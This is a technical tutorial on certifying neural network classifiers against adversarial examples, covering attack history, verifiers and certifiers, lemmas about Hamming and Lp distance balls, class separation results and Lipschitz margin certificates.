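# Certifying neural network robustness with Hamming and Lp distance bounds

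## What a robustness certificate claims

A robustness certificate is a computed proof that changing a particular input by less than a stated distance will not change a classifier's answer. Researchers build these proofs mainly for neural networks that classify images, but they can also be built for text, malware files and anything else where the distance between two inputs can be measured. The field grew out of the discovery in the early 2010s that tiny deliberate changes to an input can flip the answer of an otherwise accurate network. Many defences followed, and attackers broke many of them. A certificate rules out all attacks within the stated distance, including those nobody has thought of yet.

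A classifier here is a function that takes an input x, which is a list of numbers, scores each possible class, and returns the class with the highest score. For example, a grey image of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28, is a list of 784 brightness values, from which a digit classifier computes ten scores. The margin over a competing class is the winning class's score minus that class's score. If "3" wins with a score of 5.1 and "7" scores 3.6, the margin over "7" is 1.5. The predicted class can change only if some margin shrinks to zero, so most of the subject concerns how fast margins can shrink as the input changes.

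### Adversarial examples

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than deep learning. The earliest ones targeted linear spam filters, and *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, reports that people then began to think nonlinear classifiers might resist attacks better. Biggio, Corona and colleagues tested that idea in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017), first presented in 2013. They lowered the classifier's "malicious" score for a malicious sample by gradient descent, taking repeated small steps in the direction that reduces the score fastest, while staying within a set distance of the original sample. Their main target was a detector that judged PDF files by counting keywords. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear support vector machine, an older type of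 classifier, and the nonlinear version did only somewhat better.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep image networks and coined the term "adversarial examples" for the altered inputs. They searched for the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that would make the network return a chosen wrong class. On handwritten digits, crafted changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. The networks were therefore fragile only in rare directions that random sampling would almost never hit but an optimiser found easily. Some of the crafted images also fooled networks trained separately on different data.

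### The claim and its quantifier

Write f(x) for the class that the classifier returns, d for a distance between inputs, and ε for a radius. The perturbation ball around x is the set of all inputs x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε. The classifier is locally robust at x, with radius ε, when

for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one family of certificates, states the definition in this form for any distance. The choice of distance matters a great deal because different distances measure change differently. L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number in the input, while Hamming distance is the number of positions that changed.

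Most proof methods work with an equivalent claim about margins. In their survey *SoK*, Li, Xie and Li (2020) pose it as finding the original class's smallest margin over each competing class anywhere in the ball. If all of these minima are above zero, the classifier predicts the original class everywhere in the ball and is locally robust there.

A robustness certificate is difficult to prove because it must hold for every image in the ball. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour photographs, has 3,072 colour values per image. If each value can change by at most 2 of its 255 brightness steps, a common test setting, it has up to five options. The ball then contains up to 5³⁰⁷² images, a number with 2,148 digits. A typical attack of twenty gradient steps evaluates about twenty of them.

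### Why a failed attack proves little

One successful attack refutes local robustness at that input. A failed attack shows only that this particular search, with these settings, found nothing.

For example, in the 2013 experiments, a weakness in the attack at first made neural networks seem much harder to evade than support vector machines. Biggio and colleagues attributed this to the networks' score being almost flat far from the decision boundary (the surface where the answer changes). The gradient there was close to zero, so the search stalled after a few steps. When they added a term that pulled the sample towards known legitimate files, the search started moving again and evaded the same networks much more often.

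Five years later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reported the same problem in defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. It examined nine that claimed robustness without a proof and found that seven owed their good results to gradients that were useless to an attacker. Some cleaned up the image before classifying it, using an operation with no usable derivative. Because a cleaned image closely resembles the original, an attacker can run the cleaning step as usual but treat it as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient. With this and related techniques, the team broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Four of the seven, used alone, fell to 0% accuracy. The team left out two other defences because they came with proofs. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to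 show that no attack can work, since an attacker needs only one that does.

More careful testing still overestimated robustness. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen more published defences, although the defences' designers had already tried attacks tailored to them. They concluded that nobody can automate such attacks, because each defence needs its own. But in *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of automation, the strongest AI agent broke 18 of 24 defences written as teaching exercises and 9 of 51 taken from real research code. Those figures date from March 2025 and are probably low by now. If attacks keep getting easier, a robustness figure based on attacks alone should get less credit each year.

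The usual empirical measure of robustness is accuracy under attack, the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly after each one has been attacked. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) stresses how much this figure depends on the attack's settings. Many models that had seemed reliable scored much lower when researchers tested them with AutoAttack, a standard set of complementary attacks.

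A certificate is easier to refute than a measured accuracy. As Jung and Szyller (2026) point out in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, a single adversarial example inside a certified ball contradicts the certificate, whereas a figure such as "50% accuracy under attack" already allows for failures. Before training, they gave a small share of the training images a wrong label to plant weak spots in the network. After training, they looked for counterexamples by searching for small changes to these images that would bring back the original label. One of the networks used randomized smoothing, a certification method based on random noise. Among the planted images whose false label that network had learned, the search succeeded on 27% within the test distance of 0.25, and on none within the certified distance. The certified distance averaged 0.449 on ordinary images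 and 0.061 on the planted ones, so the method gave much weaker guarantees at the weak spots. The failure to find a counterexample is encouraging, but it does not rule one out, so the case for the certificates has to rest on the proof.

### Robust without a proof

Brau and colleagues emphasise that being robust is different from being provably robust. A network may resist every small change even though there is no practical way to prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, because a simple formula gives the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary, but those distances may be so small that the classifier is not robust.

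Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compare two networks of the same architecture on CIFAR-10, with changes of at most 2/255 per colour value. They trained the first, a "teacher", on adversarial examples, the standard way to make a network resist attacks. It classified 88.67% of unaltered images correctly and 72.41% under AutoAttack, but a leading verification program with a limit of 1,000 seconds could not prove robustness on any of the first ten images. They trained the second, a "student", with provability as an explicit goal. It classified 79.21% of unaltered images correctly and 68.39% under attack, and had a proof of robustness for 65.08%.

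Li and colleagues describe attacks and proofs as approaching the truth from opposite sides. Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and proofs give a lower bound. The student is both correct and robust on between 65.08% and 68.39% of images. For the teacher, only an upper bound of 72.41% is known. Ten images is a small sample, but a method that fails on all ten at 1,000 seconds each will not certify a test set. The teacher may well be more robust than the student. The student gave up more than nine points of ordinary accuracy in exchange for a robustness claim that others can check.

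### Verifiers, certifiers and their errors

Two kinds of program produce robustness proofs, and papers sometimes use their names interchangeably. A verifier takes a classifier, an input and a fixed radius, and either proves robustness at that radius or fails to. A certifier takes only the classifier and the input, and returns a certified radius, which is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. This bound is often much smaller than the true distance, so a small certified radius is not evidence that an adversarial example lies just outside it.

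Bisection on the radius turns a verifier into a certifier. If the radius lies between 0 and 1, the first call tests 0.5, and the second tests 0.75 if the proof succeeds or 0.25 if it fails. Ten calls narrow the range to a width of about 0.001. This works because a classifier robust at one radius is also robust at every smaller one.

A program of either kind is sound if it never certifies a non-robust input. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it either proves robustness or finds a counterexample. When an incomplete verifier answers "unknown", the user cannot tell whether the input is fragile or the proof method is too crude.

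For networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values by zero, complete verification is NP-complete, and the known methods take exponential time in the worst case. Many programs therefore use a relaxation, a simpler set or function that encloses the network's true behaviour, to compute a lower bound on the smallest margin in the ball. If the true minimum is 0.4, a program whose relaxation yields a bound of 0.1 certifies the input. A program whose looser relaxation yields −0.2 returns "unknown", although the input is robust. Neither program can issue a false certificate, because the bound never exceeds the true minimum.

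Some certificates are absolute and others hold at a stated confidence. A deterministic method never certifies an input that is not robust. A probabilistic method relies on random draws and can certify such an input by mistake. At 99.9% confidence, for example, the probability of this is at most 0.1%. That figure describes the certifier's random draws, not an attacker's chance of success. If the certificate is correct, no change within the radius changes the network's prediction. Over 10,000 inputs that are not robust at the radius in question, the expected number of false certificates is at most ten.

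### Certified accuracy

To compare whole networks, researchers fix a radius and report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate at that radius. Here is an invented test set of ten inputs, with a radius of 0.5. In practice, nobody knows the values in the third column.

| Input | Correct? | True distance to a different answer | Attack within 0.5 | Certified radius |
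|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1.40 | fails | 0.90 |
| 2 | yes | 1.10 | fails | 0.80 |
| 3 | yes | 0.90 | fails | 0.60 |
| 4 | yes | 0.80 | fails | 0.55 |
| 5 | yes | 0.70 | fails | 0.30 |
| 6 | yes | 0.45 | fails | 0.20 |
| 7 | yes | 0.30 | succeeds | 0.10 |
| 8 | yes | 0.10 | succeeds | 0.05 |
| 9 | no | 1.20 | not needed | 0.70 |
| 10 | no | 0.20 | not needed | 0.10 |

Clean accuracy, measured on unaltered inputs, is 80%. The attack finds adversarial examples for inputs 7 and 8, so accuracy under attack is 60%. This overstates robustness because the attack missed an adversarial example for input 6 at distance 0.45. The true share of inputs that are both correct and robust is 50%. Certified accuracy is 40%, because input 5 is robust but the proof method can certify it only to distance 0.30. With a sound certifier, each of these four figures is always less than or equal to the one before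 it. A stronger attack can only lower the 60% and a tighter proof can only raise the 40%, and neither can move past the true 50%.

Input 9 has a valid certificate at radius 0.5 even though the network labels it incorrectly. A certificate shows only that the network's answer stays the same throughout the ball around x, so a network that is wrong at x gives the same wrong answer everywhere in the ball. Certified accuracy excludes such inputs, which is possible only because the test set includes the correct labels. Those labels aren't available when a network is in use, so its certificates cover both right and wrong answers.

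### Routes to a proof

The methods differ mainly in how they cover every input in the ball. Lipschitz certificates bound how much the scores can change per unit of distance, then use the margin to calculate how far the input can safely move. Bound propagation works through the network layer by layer, computing a simple set that contains every value each layer could produce for inputs in the ball. Exact verifiers split the problem into cases until they can prove each case or find a counterexample. Certificates against changes to a few pixels must cover every choice of pixels and every new value for them. Randomized smoothing replaces the network with a majority vote over its predictions on many randomly altered copies of the input, and derives a radius from how large the majority is. Gaussian noise gives certificates in Euclidean distance, and other kinds of random change give them for Hamming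 and edit distance. Proof assistants, programs that check mathematical arguments line by line, can verify the certifier itself, which is useful because the theorems concern real numbers and the software computes with rounded ones.

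## Hamming and Lp distances and the lemmas about their balls

The changes that a certified radius covers depend on the distance used. On images with brightness values from 0 to 1, an L-infinity radius of 0.5 is large enough to turn the whole image a uniform grey, while an L2 radius of 0.5 is too small to turn a single black pixel white. Even so, a few short lemmas apply to all these distances.

Take two inputs x and y of d numbers each, and let δ be the list of changes, y − x.

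- The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes.
- The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The L-infinity distance is the largest absolute change.
- The Hamming distance is the number of positions where δ is not zero.

For δ = (3, 0, −4, 0), the L1 norm is 7, the L2 norm is 5, the L-infinity norm is 4, and the Hamming distance, which counts the nonzero entries of δ, is 2. For any p ≥ 1, the Lp norm is Lp(δ) = (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p). L1 and L2 are the cases p = 1 and p = 2, and L-infinity is the limit as p grows.

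All of these distances are metrics, which means that they obey three rules. The distance between two inputs is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. It is the same in both directions. Finally, a detour is never shorter than the direct route:

dist(x, z) ≤ dist(x, y) + dist(y, z).

This last rule is the triangle inequality. It holds for Hamming distance because wherever x and z differ, y must differ from at least one of them, so each position that adds one to the left side adds at least one to the right. For L1 and L-infinity it follows from |a + b| ≤ |a| + |b| at each position, and for the other Lp norms it is Minkowski's inequality.

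The distances rank changes very differently. Here are three changes to a CIFAR-10 image, with its 3,072 values:

| Change | Hamming | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| One pixel turns from black to white | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |
| A 5 × 5 patch turns from black to mid-grey | 75 | 37.5 | 4.33 | 0.5 |

L-infinity suits faint noise spread over the whole image, while Hamming distance suits a few altered pixels, flipped bits in a list of a file's features, or replaced words in a sentence. The L2 distance is nearly the same for the first two rows of the table, although one change is almost invisible and the other is an obvious white dot. L1 depends only on the total size of the changes, so one large change has the same L1 distance as many small ones that add up to it.

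Hamming distance also depends on what counts as a position. A colour pixel has three values, so the white dot counts as three changes if each value is a position and one if each pixel is. In text, replacing a word changes one position, but inserting a word shifts every later word and can change nearly every position, which is why some certificates for text use edit distance instead.

### Why L0 is not a norm

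Many papers write Hamming distance as L0, because Σ|δᵢ|^p approaches the number of non-zero entries in δ as p falls to 0. Hamming distance is a metric but not a norm. Doubling a vector must double its norm, but doubling (3, 0, −4, 0) gives (6, 0, −8, 0), which still has two non-zero entries.

A Hamming ball therefore limits how many values change but not how far each one moves. If inputs can be any real numbers, even a ball of radius 1 extends infinitely in every coordinate direction. A linear classifier with two classes multiplies each value by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If any weight is non-zero, an attacker can push the total past the threshold by moving the corresponding value far enough, so the classifier is not robust at Hamming radius 1 for any input.

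If values must stay between 0 and 1, the Hamming ball is bounded, because changing k values moves the input by at most k in L1 distance and √k in L2 distance. The linear classifier can then be robust to a few changes. It can also enforce the limit by clipping each value to a fixed range before adding them up.

Hamming balls are also not convex. For example, two inputs may each differ from x in one position while their midpoint differs from x in two.

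### Converting one norm into another

For p ≤ q, every change δ satisfies

Lq(δ) ≤ Lp(δ) ≤ d^(1/p − 1/q) · Lq(δ),

where 1/q counts as 0 for L-infinity.

Both norms scale with δ, so it is enough to prove the left inequality when Lp(δ) = 1. In that case, no entry exceeds 1 in absolute value. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a higher power never increases it, so Σ|δᵢ|^q ≤ Σ|δᵢ|^p = 1, and Lq(δ) is at most 1. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value of any entry, so it is also at most 1.

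The right inequality compares averages. Because t^(q/p) is a convex function of t, applying it to an average gives at most the average of its values:

(Σ|δᵢ|^p / d)^(q/p) ≤ Σ|δᵢ|^q / d.

Taking q-th roots and rearranging gives the result, which also follows from Hölder's inequality. For L-infinity, replace every entry by the largest one.

Neither bound can be improved. A change to a single value has the same size in every Lp norm, so it reaches the lower bound exactly, and a change of equal size to every value reaches the upper bound exactly. If only k values change, k can replace d.

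An L2 certificate of radius r is also an L1 certificate of radius r, but in L-infinity it guarantees only a radius of r/√d, where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, d is 3072 and √d is about 55.4. A common L-infinity test allows every value to change by up to 8/255. The largest such change has an L2 length of 55.4 × 8/255 = 1.74, so an L2 certificate needs a radius of at least 1.74 to cover the test. An L2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an L-infinity radius of 0.5/55.4 = 0.009, or about 2.3/255.

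Many L2 results use a much smaller radius. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, follow common practice and test at 36/255, which converts to an L-infinity radius of 0.65/255. Image files store brightness in whole steps of 1/255, so the converted guarantee covers no image file except the original. Converting from L-infinity to L2 also gives a much weaker guarantee, as an L-infinity certificate of 8/255 guarantees an L2 radius of only 0.031. A network may well be robust beyond the converted radius, but showing that requires a proof specific to the target distance.

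Binary inputs are simpler because Hamming distance, L1 distance and squared L2 distance are all equal when each value is 0 or 1. Every change has size 0 or 1, so raising it to a power makes no difference. Since k flips have an L2 length of √k, an L2 certificate of radius r covers r² flips, rounded down to a whole number. A radius of 0.5 covers none, 1.5 covers two and 3 covers nine. L-infinity distance can't be used to limit the number of flips, because it is 1 between any two different inputs. If the software stores bits as −1 and 1 instead, each flip is a change of 2, and the L2 radius covers only r²/4 flips, rounded down.

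### Moving a certificate to a nearby input

Suppose that a classifier has a certificate of radius r at x, and that x′ lies at distance s from x, with s ≤ r. Then the classifier is robust at x′ with radius r − s. For any y within r − s of x′, the triangle inequality gives

dist(x, y) ≤ s + (r − s) = r,

so y lies in the certified ball around x and gets the same answer as x. So does x′. For example, if a classifier tolerates any five flipped bits in a file's features and two have already flipped, it tolerates any three more.

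Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2022) used this transfer lemma to enlarge certificates in *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble*. They worked with randomized smoothing under Gaussian noise, whose standard formula gives the largest L2 radius provable from the vote at x alone. Using a neighbour's vote as well can give a larger one. If the neighbour's radius minus its distance from x exceeds the radius at x, that difference is also a valid radius for x. They searched for such neighbours by gradient steps. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the search enlarged the radius for more than 80% of images, by an average of 5%. Combining three balls can extend the radius a little further, but beyond that the number of balls needed grows exponentially with the dimension.

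The gain is modest given that the search classifies 1,000 noisy copies of every candidate. The search can also reduce the confidence of the certificate. If it keeps the best of 20 radii, each at 99.9% confidence, the chosen radius can have up to a 2% chance of being wrong, unless the certifier tests the chosen neighbour again with fresh noise.

### Balls with different answers cannot meet

If a classifier gives two inputs x and x′ different answers, their certified balls cannot share a point, because the classifier would have to give that point both answers. Their radii r and r′ must therefore add up to less than D, the distance between the inputs. If r + r′ were at least D, the balls would share the point reached by moving a distance r from x towards x′, or all the way to x′ if r is larger than D, because that point is within r′ of x′. The move follows a straight line in an Lp space, and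 in a Hamming space it changes r of the positions where the inputs differ to their values in x′.

This disjointness lemma limits the radius that can be certified, however the network is trained. A grey image with every value at 0.5 is within L-infinity distance 0.5 of every possible image. Therefore, if a classifier gives two images different answers, it cannot be robust at radius 0.5 at both of them.

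Error-correcting codes rely on the same geometry. A code is a set of bit strings, called code words, any two of which differ in at least D positions. A receiver who picks the nearest code word can correct up to floor((D − 1)/2) flipped bits, because balls of that radius around the code words do not overlap. The simplest example is to send every bit three times. The code words, 000 and 111, differ in three positions, so a majority vote corrects any single error. This vote is a classifier with a Hamming radius of 1 at each code word. An engineer can choose code words that are far apart, but the data determines the distances between a classifier's real inputs.

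### No useful classifier is robust everywhere

A classifier that gives at least two different answers must have inputs where it is not robust. For Hamming distance, suppose the classifier gives different answers for two inputs. Replacing one position at a time turns the first input into the second, as when "cat" becomes "dat", then "dot", then "dog". The classifier's answer must change at some step. The inputs just before and after that step differ in only one position, so the classifier is not robust at either of them, even at radius 1. The argument assumes that the classifier accepts every combination of values, including nonsense such as "dat".

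This path lemma holds even for an ideal code. Richard Hamming's seven-bit code has 16 code words, any two of which differ in at least three positions. The ball of radius 1 around a code word contains eight strings, the word itself and its seven single-bit flips. These balls don't overlap, and 16 × 8 = 128, so they cover every seven-bit string exactly once. A decoder that picks the nearest code word is robust at radius 1 only at the 16 code words. Each of the other 112 strings is one flip away from its code word, and a flip in another position moves it into a different ball.

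The same reasoning works for Lp distances if we divide the straight line between the two inputs into steps no longer than ε. However small ε is, there are two points within ε of each other that get different answers. Brau and colleagues draw a related conclusion from continuity. A classifier's answer jumps at the decision boundary, so no constant can limit how fast the answer changes, and any such limit has to apply to the scores instead.

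We can therefore reasonably ask for robustness only at particular inputs, such as test images, with the boundary passing between them. Even these inputs may have to lie close to the boundary. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) used concentration of measure to show that, if the positions of an input vary independently and a classifier errs on a fixed share of inputs, changing on the order of √d positions can produce an error from almost any input.

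### When the classes are far apart

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) asked whether the classes in real datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. They call data r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart, and prove that for such data there is a classifier that is correct and robust within r of every example. This classifier assigns each input to the class of the nearest example among all those the data source could produce.

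The proof is another use of the triangle inequality. Take an example x of class A and move it by a distance t < r to a new point x′. Some member of class A, namely x, is within t of x′. For any example z of another class,

2r ≤ dist(x, z) ≤ t + dist(x′, z),

so z is at least 2r − t away from x′, which is more than t. Class A is still the nearest. At a distance of exactly r there can be a tie. If two examples of different classes are exactly 2r apart, the point halfway between them is in both balls, and by the disjointness lemma no classifier can be robust at radius r at both. The theorem strictly needs a slightly larger gap or a slightly smaller radius, which makes no practical difference.

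Yang and colleagues then measured the gaps in four image datasets, using L-infinity distance and values from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | Smallest gap between training images of different classes | Smallest gap between a test image and a training image of another class | Gap required (twice the usual test radius) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
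| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs in nine classes) | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.01 |

Every gap is more than twice the test radius, as the lemma requires. SVHN has the smallest margin, with a gap of 0.094 where the lemma requires more than 0.062. For CIFAR-10, there is a classifier that is correct on every training image and robust to changes of almost 0.106, or about 27 brightness steps.

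These figures exclude a few images. One SVHN image appeared twice, labelled first as a 1 and then as a 5, and three Restricted ImageNet images appeared under both the cat and dog labels. The distance between identical copies is zero, so no classifier can label both correctly.

These results undercut the explanation that robust networks tend to be less accurate because robustness and accuracy inevitably conflict. A theoretical example by Tsipras and colleagues, often cited for that view, uses overlapping classes, but the classes in these benchmarks do not overlap at the radii that researchers test.

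Separation is a weak property, though. When the team assigned labels at random in one control experiment, the smallest gap between CIFAR-10 training images with different labels fell from 0.212 to 0.125, which is still double the required 0.062. The average distance from a training image to the nearest one with a different label fell only from 0.479 to 0.476. Most of the separation therefore exists because any two photographs differ a lot in at least one value. A robust classifier exists even for random labels, which nobody could learn to predict on new images.

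### Why existence does not make learning easy

Yang and colleagues also trained standard networks with access to the test images. On CIFAR-10, such a network classified 99.99% of test images correctly under attack. This suggests that networks of ordinary size can represent a robust classifier for these images, although the evidence comes from attacks, not proofs. Without that access, much of the robustness did not carry over from training images to new ones. The best training method they first compared reached 91% accuracy under attack on training images but 49% on test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised the test accuracy to 52%.

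One reason is that constructing the classifier in the existence proof requires knowing every possible member of each class. With only a training set, the natural substitute is to copy the label of the nearest training image. This works if every new image is close to a training image, which in high dimensions requires an enormous training set. Prach and Lampert prove that if some classifier is robust at L-infinity radius δ, the nearest-neighbour rule reaches 99% robust accuracy at radius δ/2, given 37 × ⌈1/δ⌉^d training examples, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For CIFAR-10 and δ = 8/255, that number has more than 4,600 digits. Real images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, and Prach and Lampert estimate an effective dimension of about 28 from the distances between neighbours. Even so, a collection would need at least 10³¹ images for an image to typically have a neighbour at an L2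 distance of about 1.

Other methods might need less data, but Prach and Lampert also construct problems where no method does. Each input has d − 1 values chosen at random from −1 and 1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label of −1 or 1 to every combination. The last value is a tiny number with the same sign as the label. A classifier that uses only the last value is always right and easy to learn. However, an attacker can set that value to zero with a tiny change, so a robust classifier has to apply the rule to the other values. Such a classifier exists, and it tolerates any L2 change smaller than 1, because rounding each of the other values to −1 or 1 undoes the change. But since the rule is arbitrary, training examples give no information about unseen combinations. With 23 dimensions and 50,000 training examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, the examples cover at most 1.2% of the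 roughly 4.2 million combinations. No learning method can then exceed 50.6% average robust accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

CIFAR-10 shows signs of the same problem. Prach and Lampert split its images into 3,072 perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the images vary along them. The last 2,560 directions contain about 2% of the variation, so small changes can easily swamp them. A standard network that saw only those directions still classified 85% of test images correctly. When they added back the 16 directions with the most variation, ordinary accuracy was 86%, but certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 36/255 was only 35% for a network built to be certifiable. With all directions, the two figures were 94% and 62%. Each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about five percentage points.

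Network size can also be an obstacle. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, prove that a ReLU network can robustly fit N separated training examples with roughly N × d weights. This is consistent with the near-perfect scores of the networks trained on the test images. They also prove that robustness on new examples can require a number of weights that grows exponentially with d, even when the classes are separated and a hyperplane divides them perfectly. If the data lie on a curved surface of lower dimension k, the required number grows exponentially with k instead.

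Like the construction by Prach and Lampert, this one uses a faint but reliable clue to mask an arbitrary rule. Photographs may be easier to classify robustly. People recognise them accurately even after small changes, which suggests that their labels follow a rule much simpler than an arbitrary table.

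## Certificates from margins and Lipschitz constants

Even when training finds a robust classifier, someone still has to prove that it is robust. The proofs that take the least computation need only two numbers: the margin at the input, and a limit on how fast the margin can fall as the input moves. These give the exact distance to the decision boundary for a linear classifier, but only a lower bound for a deep network. Much of the research described here tries to keep that bound from being too small to be useful.

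### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier gives class j the score wⱼ · x + bⱼ, where wⱼ is a list of weights, bⱼ is a constant, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Suppose it predicts class c with a margin of m over class j, and let v = w_c − wⱼ. A change δ in the input changes this margin by v · δ, and Hölder's inequality limits the size of that number:

|v · δ| ≤ Lq(v) · Lp(δ), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

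Lq is the dual norm of Lp. L2 is its own dual, and L1 and L-infinity are dual to each other. We can prove the inequality by first scaling v and δ so that both norms are 1. For p strictly between 1 and infinity, Young's inequality gives |vᵢδᵢ| ≤ |δᵢ|^p/p + |vᵢ|^q/q at each position, so the sum of |vᵢδᵢ| over all positions is at most 1/p + 1/q = 1. If p is infinity, replacing each |δᵢ| in that sum by the largest one gives the same bound. If p is 1, replacing each |vᵢ| by the largest one does too.

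The margin therefore stays positive as long as Lp(δ) is less than m / Lq(v). Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) point out in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* that this bound is exact for linear classifiers, because some δ always reaches equality. With several competing classes, the distance to the boundary is the smallest of these ratios. This distance can be larger if inputs must stay in a fixed range, such as 0 to 1.

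For example, let v = (3, −4) and m = 2.

| Distance | Dual norm of v | Distance to the boundary | Change that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4 | 0.5 | (0, 0.5) |
| L2 | 5 | 0.4 | (−0.24, 0.32) |
| L-infinity | 7 | 0.286 | (−0.286, 0.286) |

The best L1 attack changes only the input value with the largest weight, but the best L-infinity attack changes every value, so many tiny weights can add up to a serious weakness in L-infinity distance. If all 3,072 entries of v for a CIFAR-10 classifier are 0.01 or −0.01, the dual norm is 30.7, and changing each value by about 8/255 reduces a margin of 1 to zero.

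### The margin theorem

A network's scores don't depend on the input through one fixed list of weights, so the proof needs a substitute for Lq(v). Write s(x) for the list of all class scores. The scores have Lipschitz constant K if, for all inputs x and y,

Lp(s(x) − s(y)) ≤ K · Lp(x − y).

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of successive layers gives an upper bound on the constant of the whole chain. If one layer increases distances at most 3-fold and the next at most 2-fold, the two together increase them at most 6-fold. For L2 distance, the constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU has constant 1 for every Lp distance, because replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers further apart.

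The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) lists the L2 constants of other common components. It gives 1/4 for the sigmoid function and 1/2 for softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, correcting earlier papers that gave 1 for both. Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, raise the bound. A block that computes x + g(x) has a constant of at most 1 + K_g, where K_g is the constant of g. For twelve such blocks in a row, each with K_g = 1, the bound is 2¹² = 4,096.

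The margin theorem turns K into a certificate. Suppose the network predicts class c at x, and its smallest margin over any other class is m. Then it still predicts c after any change δ with

Lp(δ) < m / (2^(1/q) · K).

To prove this, pick a competing class j, and let e be the list with 1 in position c, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. The margin over j is then e · s(x), and the change δ reduces it by

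1. e · (s(x) − s(x + δ)), by the definition of e,
2. which is at most Lq(e) · Lp(s(x) − s(x + δ)), by Hölder's inequality,
3. which equals 2^(1/q) · Lp(s(x) − s(x + δ)), because e has two entries of size 1,
4. which is at most 2^(1/q) · K · Lp(δ), by the definition of K.

If the last quantity is less than m, the margin over every other class stays positive, so the prediction does not change. At exactly the stated distance, two classes could tie.

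The factor 2^(1/q) is 1 for L1, √2 for L2 and 2 for L-infinity. In L-infinity, the winning score can fall by K · Lp(δ) while a competing score rises by the same amount, whereas in L1 the two changes can total at most K · Lp(δ). Only the last step uses the distance between inputs, so the theorem also works for other distances, such as edit distance for text. On binary inputs, an L1 certificate is also a Hamming certificate.

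Once K is known, a certificate requires almost no computation beyond the network's usual forward pass, because the certifier only divides the margin by a fixed number.

### How loose the product can be

Here is a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and two classes. The first layer multiplies the inputs by 3 and 1, and after the ReLU, the second layer multiplies the results by 1 and 3. The scores are therefore 3 · max(0, x₁) and 3 · max(0, x₂). At the input (1, 0.5), the scores are 3 and 1.5, so the margin is 1.5.

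Both weight matrices have spectral norm 3, so the product bound is K = 9 and the certified L2 radius is 1.5 / (√2 × 9) = 0.118. But the whole network stretches distances by at most a factor of 3, because the two layers stretch different directions. With the true constant, K = 3, the radius is 1.5 / (√2 × 3) = 0.354. This radius happens to be exact, since the nearest input with a tie, (0.75, 0.75), is 0.354 away.

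In this example, the product bound makes the radius three times too small. The errors multiply across layers, so if the product overestimates the stretching by a factor of two per layer, the certified radius for a ten-layer network is 1,024 times too small.

A large margin doesn't certify robustness if the network's Lipschitz constant is unknown. Brau and colleagues plotted the margins of two networks around the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. The other network, built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, had a certified radius of about 0.24.

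### Global and local constants

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so certifiers generally use upper bounds. They also don't need a bound that holds for all inputs, since only the slopes within the perturbation ball matter. Hein and Andriushchenko built their certificate on this fact. For a differentiable network, let G(R) be the largest Lq norm of the margin's gradient anywhere within distance R of x. The margin cannot reach zero within a distance of

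min(R, m / G(R)).

The cap at R is necessary because the gradient could be larger outside that ball. The certifier can try several values of R and keep the best result. Suppose the margin is 1, and the gradient norm is at most 1.5 within distance 0.3, at most 2 within 0.6 and at most 4 within 1. The three certified radii are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.25, so the certifier keeps 0.5.

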